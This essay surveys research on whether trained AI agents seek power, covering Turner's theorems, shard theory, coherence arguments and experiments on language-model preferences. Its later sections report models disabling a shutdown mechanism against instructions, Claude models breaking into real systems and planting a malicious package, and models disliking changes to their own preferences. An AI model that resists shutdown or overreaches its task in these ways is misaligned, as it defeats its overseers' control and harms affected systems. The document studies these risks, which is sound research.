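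Also in 2024, Turner withdrew his endorsement of a 2021 post that had introduced the orbit results. He still considered its technical explanations correct, but thought its speculation was wrong, including a suggestion that deceptive AI would be prevalent. One theorem in that post tries to get from a count to a probability. Suppose that simpler reward functions are likelier, with each extra bit of program length halving the probability. Any program for a reward function that doesn't favour power can be turned into one that does by adding a short instruction to swap some rewards. If that instruction takes C bits, then

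P(power-seeking) ≥ 2^(−C) × P(not power-seeking)

So a preference for simplicity cannot rule out power-seeking goals altogether. But if C is 20, the guaranteed minimum is only about one part in a million. Turner thought the true figure was much higher, and he may well be right, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.

By October 2024, Turner felt proud looking back on the 281 theorems in his thesis, but he also wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* so that it would stop misleading people about what reinforcement learning produces. He judged shard theory "broadly correct", although he wished he had called it a frame instead of a theory and had set out its claims as numbered propositions that people could challenge. He also found it harder to say what the shards of a chatbot would be than those of a person or a maze-solving network.

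Turner retracted no proofs in these notes. He withdrew the idea that reward is what a trained agent wants, and with it the claim that optimal policies help forecast what training will produce. He still considered the theorems relevant to agents that plan with an internal utility function. Shard theory raises the question of whether training produces such agents, which can't be answered from the theorems.

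Turner still thought AI could be dangerous. In a 2025 talk at Grinnell College, his alma mater, he put the chance of human extinction from artificial general intelligence at 10% or more, which he called a gut feeling. He listed rogue AI among the real risks and gave an argument similar to Omohundro's, that a superintelligent system has goals that conflict with ours and serves them best by stopping people from getting in its way. He said that his thesis had addressed whether such systems would actually try to overthrow human control, and that the answer depends on how the machine makes decisions.

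### Retargetability

One of Turner's results was less exposed to these objections. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli showed that the orbit argument holds without assuming that the agent is optimal. It requires only a decision procedure that someone can redirect by changing its settings, a property they call retargetability.

Their example is a Pac-Man with three possible endings. A ghost can kill him at once, or he can survive and finish with a cherry or an apple. Let θ stand for the settings of the procedure that makes the choice, such as the utilities it gives to the three endings. The procedure is retargetable from death to fruit if one fixed way of swapping entries in θ turns every setting that favours death into one that favours fruit. Then, among the settings in each orbit that favour either side, at least half favour fruit.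 Often several different swaps work. If n of them do, always give distinct results, and stay within the set of settings under consideration, then settings that favour fruit outnumber those that favour death by at least n to 1.

The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three endings in six ways. A maximizer chooses death in the two where the ghost has the 10, and fruit in the other four. A minimizer, which picks the worst ending, also chooses death in only two. A satisficer that picks at random among endings worth at least 4 always survives in two and has an even chance of surviving in the other four, so no assignment makes it more likely to die than to survive. The result also covers agents that usually but not always take the better option, and agents that think of a few plans at random and choose the best. It also covers a procedure that uses no utilities, but reads a number from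 one to six and picks the ghost only if the number is one.

Turner and Tadepalli's result strengthens the classic argument because their agents can be fairly irrational and still seek power under most parameter settings. Omohundro's argument relied on self-improvement to turn a machine into a rational maximizer, and Bostrom doubted that the pressure to become one was as strong as Omohundro claimed.

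Having more options isn't enough for the theorem to apply, however. Turner gave a small counterexample in which one action leads to outcome 1 for certain, while the other offers a choice between two gambles. One gamble has a 70% chance of outcome 2 and a 30% chance of outcome 3, and the other reverses the odds. Suppose two of the three outcomes are worth 1 and the remaining one is worth 0. The first action is better whenever outcome 1 is worth 1, which is true in two of the three possible arrangements, because the better gamble then has only a 70% chance of yielding 1. The theorem requires the larger set of options to contain something like a copy of the smaller one, and here it doesn't.

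The results about agents that decide by expected utility don't directly cover an agent made of shards, because its choices depend on its current situation as well as on how good the outcomes are. But Turner and Tadepalli also apply their theorem to the training process. In that case, the settings are the reward function used in training, and the output is a trained agent, whatever its internal structure.

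In the toy world with the candy, an agent rewarded for candy would develop a candy shard and take the candy. If the reward were for the chocolate or the hug instead, training that explored far enough would develop a corresponding shard and teach the agent to wait. Two of the three rewards therefore produce an agent that waits, which matches the earlier two-thirds result without assuming a utility maximizer. Turner and Tadepalli similarly speculated that different rewards would train different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities.

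Some algorithms don't explore far enough to be retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which treasure lies behind a series of traps. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, couldn't learn to leave the first room, so changing the rewards in other rooms couldn't change its behavior. If an algorithm can reach the nearby rooms but stays put because the key in the first room is worth more than a sword elsewhere, swapping those two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expected better training methods to be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

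But the theorem may not carry over to shards, because a shard can be more like a reflex than a plan. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish retargeting an agent toward different outcomes from retargeting it toward different actions. Suppose climbing down a ladder is the only one of five first moves that keeps the player alive. If changing the reward only changes which first move the agent has learned to make, most of the options lead to death. The baby's early habit of grabbing whatever pouch is in front of it is closer to this case. The later juice shard, which bids for plans that the child expects to end in juice, is closer to retargeting toward outcomes, which the theorem requires.

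The swapped reward functions must also be among those under consideration. A company would not train a cleaning robot on a reward function that swaps the value of a clean floor with that of a puddle, for example. If the count includes only rewards that a company might plausibly use, it may leave out the necessary swaps, and the theorem then does not apply. Turner suggested training agents in simulation on a range of reasonable rewards to see how easily their behavior can be redirected, which would be more informative about shards than any further proof.

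### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, the DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to connect counting reward functions with predicting what a trained agent will do. They accepted that an agent may not learn to want the training reward, and that training shapes whatever it does learn. So they counted only the goals consistent with how the agent behaved in training.

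They call this the training-compatible goal set. It contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action in each training state was the best available. Their example is CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are both in the set. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

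Now put the trained agent in a situation it has never seen, where one action shuts it down. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative. The agent collects the reward for being off only once, whereas it can keep returning to some other states and collect their reward each time. Let r(off) be the reward for shutdown, r(stay) the reward for one of those other states, and V the number of visits to it that the agent can expect, with later visits discounted. Suppose that V is greater than 1 and that shutdown is nevertheless the best choice. Then

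r(off) ≥ V × r(stay)

so being off must have the higher reward of the two. Swap the two rewards, and returning to the other state is worth V × r(off), which is more than shutdown now offers. The agent should stay on. Because neither state appeared in training, the swap doesn't affect how well the goal fits the training data, and the new goal is still in the set. If there are n states like this, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. With 100 of them, that is 99%.

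V is greater than 1 even for a place that takes the agent ten steps longer to reach than shutdown, provided the agent can stay there for good and the discount rate γ is above about 0.84.

The proof is neat, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. In Turner's version, an agent that is off stays off and keeps receiving that state's reward, while here it receives the reward only once, which favors survival even before the counting argument begins. The ban on negative rewards also matters, because an agent that receives a negative reward at every step has a reason to prefer being shut off.

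Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal. They describe a goal as a set of internal representations of outcomes that the agent favours or disfavours, which a shard theorist could almost accept. They then treat this set as equivalent to a single reward function, which shard theory rejects. An agent whose shards respond to different contexts might have no stable ranking of the states in a new environment.

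They also assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. The addition example counts most against this assumption. The theorem lets the reward of each unseen state vary freely, so a coin that was valuable in every training level could have no more reward than a patch of wall in a new one. But real networks carry over features from training. When the coin moved, the CoinRun agent still ran to the end of the level, as it always had. The result shows that good behavior in training doesn't by itself rule out avoiding shutdown later, but the 99% is a fraction of a mathematical set, not a forecast of how trained networks will behave.

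### How strong a claim the argument needs

Two philosophers have since assessed the whole line of work, and neither rejects instrumental convergence outright. Christian Tarsney argued in 2025 that the claim that power is useful for most goals has at least some truth but may not predict much, because one often can't rank an agent's options by power without already knowing something about its goals.

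Turner gives an example of how this can happen. Two roommates agree that one will choose tonight's ice cream shop and the other will choose where they live next year. By Turner's measure, the first gained power if only the near future matters and the second did if the distant future counts for a lot, so who gained power depends on what an agent cares about. Tarsney thought the claim was more predictive for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. That makes sense, since an agent that could have everything doesn't need to choose between tonight and next year. The theory is therefore most useful for systems that least resemble any that people can test.

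Thorstad had asked what the power-seeking theorems, including those of Turner and Tadepalli and of Krakovna and Kramar, contribute to the case that AI may soon be an existential threat. In a 2026 paper, Thorstad extended the criticism to the other leading defences of instrumental convergence, concluding that none establishes a version of the thesis strong enough to support the argument that AI will disempower humanity.

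The weak version is easily mistaken for the strong one. A Pac-Man that avoids ghosts keeps its options open without taking anything from anybody. Turner and Tadepalli mention a robot mapmaker whose owners would want it to keep itself from being deactivated. For such behaviour to lead to a catastrophe, an agent has to want much more power than its task requires and be willing and able to take it from people. Turner once suggested informally why an agent might take power from others. He reasoned that most goals would favour control, because an agent that controls everything can arrange more things to its liking than one that shares the world, and that deception is one way to get control. He conceded that deception is very hard to identify in a Markov decision process.

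## Whether agents made of shards would seek power anyway, 2022 to 2026

Many critics of shard theory accept that training produces something messier than a utility maximizer. But they doubt that an agent would stay messy as it became more capable, or that messiness would keep it from seeking power. Some people who like the theory also expect agents to become more coherent over time.

### How one shard could come to dominate

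In December 2022 the AI researcher Lawrence Chan, who was not on Turner and Pope's team, condensed shard theory into nine theses, one of which is that "agentic shards will seize power". Three others describe the agent: it consists of shards, the shards mostly care about concepts in its world model, and they bid for plans in ways shaped by reinforcement learning. Another is that the reward function is a poor guide to what the agent pursues. Three concern training: values depend heavily on the course of training and little on the network's architecture, developers could reliably shape values by changing the reward schedule, and a network learning a goal other than the intended one need not be a problem for alignment. The last is that the theory describes people well.

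A shard can seek power inside the agent by weakening other shards. An agentic shard has a specific goal and pursues it strategically in every context, while other shards may be little more than reflexes. A health shard might lead someone to avoid the candy store or hide the Oreos, so that the candy shard never becomes active and isn't reinforced, while the health shard keeps getting stronger.

Chan sketched a toy model in which each shard i has a score z_i, and the agent follows that shard with probability

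P(i) = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

When the two shards have equal scores, the agent follows each one half the time. If the health shard's score then rises by 5 while the candy shard's stays the same, the agent follows the candy shard only 0.7% of the time. It now behaves almost as if it had a single goal, although training never weakened the candy shard.

The mechanism works only if the agent chooses its own experiences. A developer who trains a model on a fixed mix of tasks decides which contexts the model encounters, and an agentic shard can't easily keep rival shards out of them. Chan was unsure whether shards would compete for control or merge, but expected agents to become more coherent either way.

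### Values under reflection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of AI takeover, argued in 2022 that an agent's eventual values are hard to predict from its shards. He was responding to Turner's sketch of how to train an AI that cares about diamonds. To make the AI intelligent, developers would have to reward it for much besides diamonds, so it would acquire many other shards. Once it could examine its own values, the values it ended up with would depend on how it resolved the conflicts among them.

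Soares pointed out that people who could never bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one can still drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, they might extend their concern to people out of sight, or they might decide that they care too much about people nearby. People don't always resolve such conflicts in favor of the stronger feeling. Someone who greatly enjoys mocking their opponents and feels only slightly uneasy about it may, on reflection, side with the unease.

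This is a good reason to doubt predictions of an agent's final values, but a weaker reason to expect the agent to seek power, because reflection could strengthen an objection to taking power as easily as a desire for it.

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) described a more specific route to power-seeking, in which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Utilitarians do this when they replace many separate moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare. An AI that valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might similarly come to value power over the world. One that started with other values, such as human morality and coordination with other AIs, might instead come to value general benevolence. In shard terms, a coalition could leave some shards with almost no influence. Ngo gave the example of a person who values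 honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, and starts lying whenever it is useful.

Ngo also described an opposing force, which he called conservatism, the tendency of agents to preserve the values they have. People, for example, rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food. He thought AIs might systematize their values less than people do, because human brains have tighter limits on size and data and so need simplicity more.

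A commenter asked why a mind that valued three things would replace them with a simpler fourth, when it could use the fourth as a shortcut and keep checking the results against the original three. Ngo answered that when the original values conflict, there is often no clear verdict. For example, many people approve of pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley but not of pushing a man into its path, and they also believe that using a lever makes no moral difference. Ngo is probably right that a capable agent would want to resolve such conflicts, but it could do so one at a time, by adding exceptions to its rules, and never arrive at an overriding value.

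In a 2024 exchange, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked Turner whether the shards wouldn't eventually settle on a compromise utility function. Turner agreed that a wide range of shard-based minds would. His example was an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. If its dog shard makes it daydream about dogs at work, it may end up with fewer of both, so both shards have reason to favor a better way of making decisions.

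Turner denied that the result would be the single-minded maximizer of the classic argument. He argued that the agent would use its shards to evaluate any proposed utility function before adopting it, and would reject one if it foresaw that the function would lead it to fill the universe with tiny objects that barely counted as dogs or diamonds. The agent would also work mostly on becoming coherent in situations it expected to face. Dai replied that the agent might choose badly, that a function acceptable to its shards might be terrible for people, and that competition might force agents to become maximizers before they were ready.

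Turner's answer works better against bizarre goals than against power-seeking. An agent that wants ordinary dogs and ordinary diamonds can still get more of both with more land and money. Another shard would have to steer it away from taking them by force, and that shard's influence would have to survive the compromise. In a separate exchange, Turner acknowledged that shard theory has a substantial gap in explaining how simple shards develop into a reflective planner.

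### Bargaining over pizza

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, tried to show that parts with different preferences have an incentive to become a single maximizer. They imagined two people, David and John, who have to share a pizza and who value the toppings as follows:

| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
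| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The pair occasionally get offers to swap their pizza for another, and either can veto a swap. John vetoes replacing mushroom with anchovy, and David vetoes replacing anchovy with pepperoni. No utility function fits these choices. Since they won't swap mushroom and anchovy in either direction, a utility function would have to give those two the same number, and the same goes for anchovy and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have the same number too, but both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

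They can do better with a contract. John agrees to let anchovy sometimes replace mushroom, and in return David agrees to let pepperoni sometimes replace anchovy. If each concession applies on an extra 10% of evenings, they eat anchovy as often as before but have pepperoni instead of mushroom on 10% of evenings, and each gains 0.1 on average. Wentworth and Lorell argue that gains like this remain available until the pair's joint preferences fit a utility function.

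The argument assumes that David and John agree about which offers are likely, and that they plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell admit that the second assumption is inconsistent, although it could describe a system whose preferences a designer or a training process had fixed beforehand.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley had already attacked the broader idea that a capable agent must either maximize expected utility or lose out. Thornley pointed out that the expected utility theorem Omohundro relied on does not mention exploitation. It establishes that an agent's choices fit a utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. One of these, completeness, requires the agent to rank any two options or be exactly indifferent between them.

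Real preferences can have gaps. Someone may be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would decide it, but they may well still be unable to choose. This seems to make them easy to exploit, since they might swap the egg for the album and then give up the album plus a dollar to get the egg back. Thornley proposes a policy of never accepting anything worse than an option already turned down. The policy prevents all exploitation of this kind. It also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that those preferences don't run in circles and that the agent knows which trades are coming and can reason backward from them.

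Replying to Wentworth and Lorell, Thornley argued that a pair who knew a pepperoni offer was coming would accept anchovy to get to it, and would need no contract. Wentworth objected that agents seldom know which offers will come. Thornley answered that they could plan with probabilities, but conceded that an agent would have no particular reason to keep the gaps in its preferences, and that choices made under the policy would gradually fill some of them.

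Thornley is right that no theorem shows that a capable agent must become a maximizer, but Wentworth and Lorell show that an agent could often gain by becoming more like one. Their argument fits shards less well than it fits David and John, who are both present when they draw up the contract, because a shard may be inactive when the others bargain. Bargaining also takes computation, which led Pope to abandon the idea of perfect trade between shards.

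Incomplete preferences also don't protect against power-seeking where an agent's parts agree. For example, David and John both like sausage best, so neither would veto it.

### Power without a single goal

An agent whose goals never merge may still seek power if the same resources would help it achieve several of them. Most people, for example, want money and avoid danger, even though nobody's choices fit a single utility function very well. Whether this carries over to an agent made of shards depends on how the agent combines the shards' bids.

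Turner's toy world can illustrate this, using hypothetical bids that come from neither Turner nor Pope. Suppose the agent can foresee all three endings from the start. Its candy shard bids 3 for taking the candy, its chocolate shard bids 2 for waiting and then choosing chocolate, and its hug shard bids 2 for waiting and then choosing the hug. The agent takes the candy if it follows the single plan with the highest bid, but it waits if it adds up the bids for each first move, because waiting gets 4 and the candy gets 3. If the candy is out of sight, so that its shard is only weakly active and bids 1, the agent waits under both rules, by 2 to 1 or by 4 to 1.

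As Chan noted, shard theory doesn't specify how an agent combines bids. Adding up the bids for each first move exaggerates the appeal of waiting, because the agent can have the chocolate or the hug but not both. But a plan to earn enough money for some chocolate and a train ticket to an affectionate friend would attract both bids of 2 and beat the visible candy under either rule. Shared resources should therefore attract such an agent more reliably than open options do.

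Shards can also bid against a plan. If getting the money required theft, and an honesty shard bid 2 against stealing, the plan's total would fall from 4 to 2 and the agent would take the candy. Power-seeking doesn't require one coherent goal, but depending on its training, an agent made of shards may have strong influences against particular ways of getting power.

### Coherent answers, inconsistent behavior

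Some of the best evidence that language models have coherent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. In their version, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency:

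P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the scaled difference into a probability. The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one from Memphis to New York to Chicago and back. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

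The results on power were mixed. Models of all sizes moderately favored outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, while larger models mostly disliked outcomes that would give it coercive power. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, which resembles the classic drive to keep one's goals intact. But Mazeika and colleagues cautioned that this doesn't show models resist such changes in practice.

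These results fit a single utility function well. But they come mostly from one kind of context, two-option questionnaires, which an agent made of shards could also answer consistently. The more informative test is whether the same preferences guide a model in other tasks.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran such a test on seven models. They fitted a utility function to each model's choices, and it correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, framed as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Panels of other language models compared the results without seeing what was at stake.

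Across 8,400 pairs, the judges preferred the work done for the favored outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because when directly urged to try hard, they produced the preferred version in 76.8% of comparisons. The stakes did affect their work in at least one case. When winning would fund something harmful, the judges preferred their work over work with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time.

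The models may have doubted that any sponsor existed, and a hypothetical donation is a weak incentive. Still, a maximizer that believed the offer should have worked harder for the outcomes it preferred. The results fit shard theory better, because a preference shaped the models' answers in one context and had no detectable effect in another. A harmful cause may also have activated an aversion that training had reinforced.

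Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being erratic. They gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini the same questions at least 30 times each and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error consists of bias, which recurs on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models in one family were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were about as inconsistent as smaller models or slightly more so. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer on nearly every attempt when asked about being disconnected.

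Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This conclusion goes further than their measurements. A chess player who blunders at random in hard positions still wants to win. The share of error due to variance can also rise while both bias and variance fall. If bias² falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and variance from 0.10 to 0.03, total error drops by 80%, but variance's share of it rises from 50% to 75%.

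Randomness also isn't evidence for shards in particular. Shard theory predicts that an agent's behavior will vary between contexts, but it doesn't predict that behavior will vary each time the agent meets the same context. The results count against a reliable maximizer, but they fit a noisy maximizer about as well as they fit an agent made of shards.

### Shutdown and break-ins

Experiments on shutdown come closer to the behavior that instrumental convergence predicts. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave language models a series of simple problems and warned them that their computer might shut down before they finished. Several leading models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism and kept working, even when they were instructed to allow the shutdown. How often they did this depended heavily on the wording and placement of the instructions.

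The models resembled Omohundro's chess robot in that they avoided shutdown while trying to complete a task. Their sensitivity to wording fits context-dependent influences better than a settled goal of survival. This is only partly reassuring, because their behavior suggests that a tendency to finish tasks may be enough to make a model resist shutdown in some contexts.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four cybersecurity incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The company had told the models that they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 placed a malicious package in a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

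The incidents are weak evidence for instrumental convergence, because breaking into systems was part of the task, not a means the models had found to some other end. A model with long-term plans of its own would also have had a reason to hide what it was doing. The behavior looks more like a strong drive to complete the task, with too little to make the models stop and check. That fits shard theory, and it shows that a model can do harm without any lasting goal.

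### Amodei's case against single-goal models

In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the view that misaligned power-seeking is inevitable, arguing that its proponents had mistaken a loose argument about incentives for a proof. He said they assume that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers had found its models to be much more psychologically complex. Amodei still considered power-seeking a real risk, but expected it to arise in less predictable ways.

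One critic replied that the complexity of current models is irrelevant, because competition in markets, biology and computer security rewards the pursuit of power however the competitors work internally. The critic argued that a system that doesn't seek power will be weaker than one that does, and that even if one developer builds the weaker system, another can make a stronger one with relatively little extra effort.

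A defender of Amodei answered with the example of a programming agent. It might understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing some software and still write the code instead, because training had shaped it to write code, not to maximize the probability that the software exists. Human experts often work this way, relying on trained judgment instead of calculating every consequence. The defender granted that some achievements, such as landing people on the Moon, also require deliberate planning toward a distant goal.

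The critic shifts the argument from what training produces to what competition selects. This is a serious concern about a world with many developers, but the critic gives no evidence that the more dangerous system would be easy to build. The programming agent example is convincing for short tasks, but less convincing for an agent that has to run a project for months, get around obstacles and secure its own resources. Developers would have to train such an agent to plan ahead, and Turner had excluded that case from his reassurances.

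A participant in the discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* thought that shard theory describes current language models fairly well but would stop applying as they became more intelligent and reflected more on their values. The participant predicted that, by default, they would then become maximizers or start to treat reward as their goal, and thought that delaying this change might be a useful safety strategy. Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning made errors less consistent, which gives this prediction no support so far, though reasoning about a science question is quite different from reasoning about what to value.
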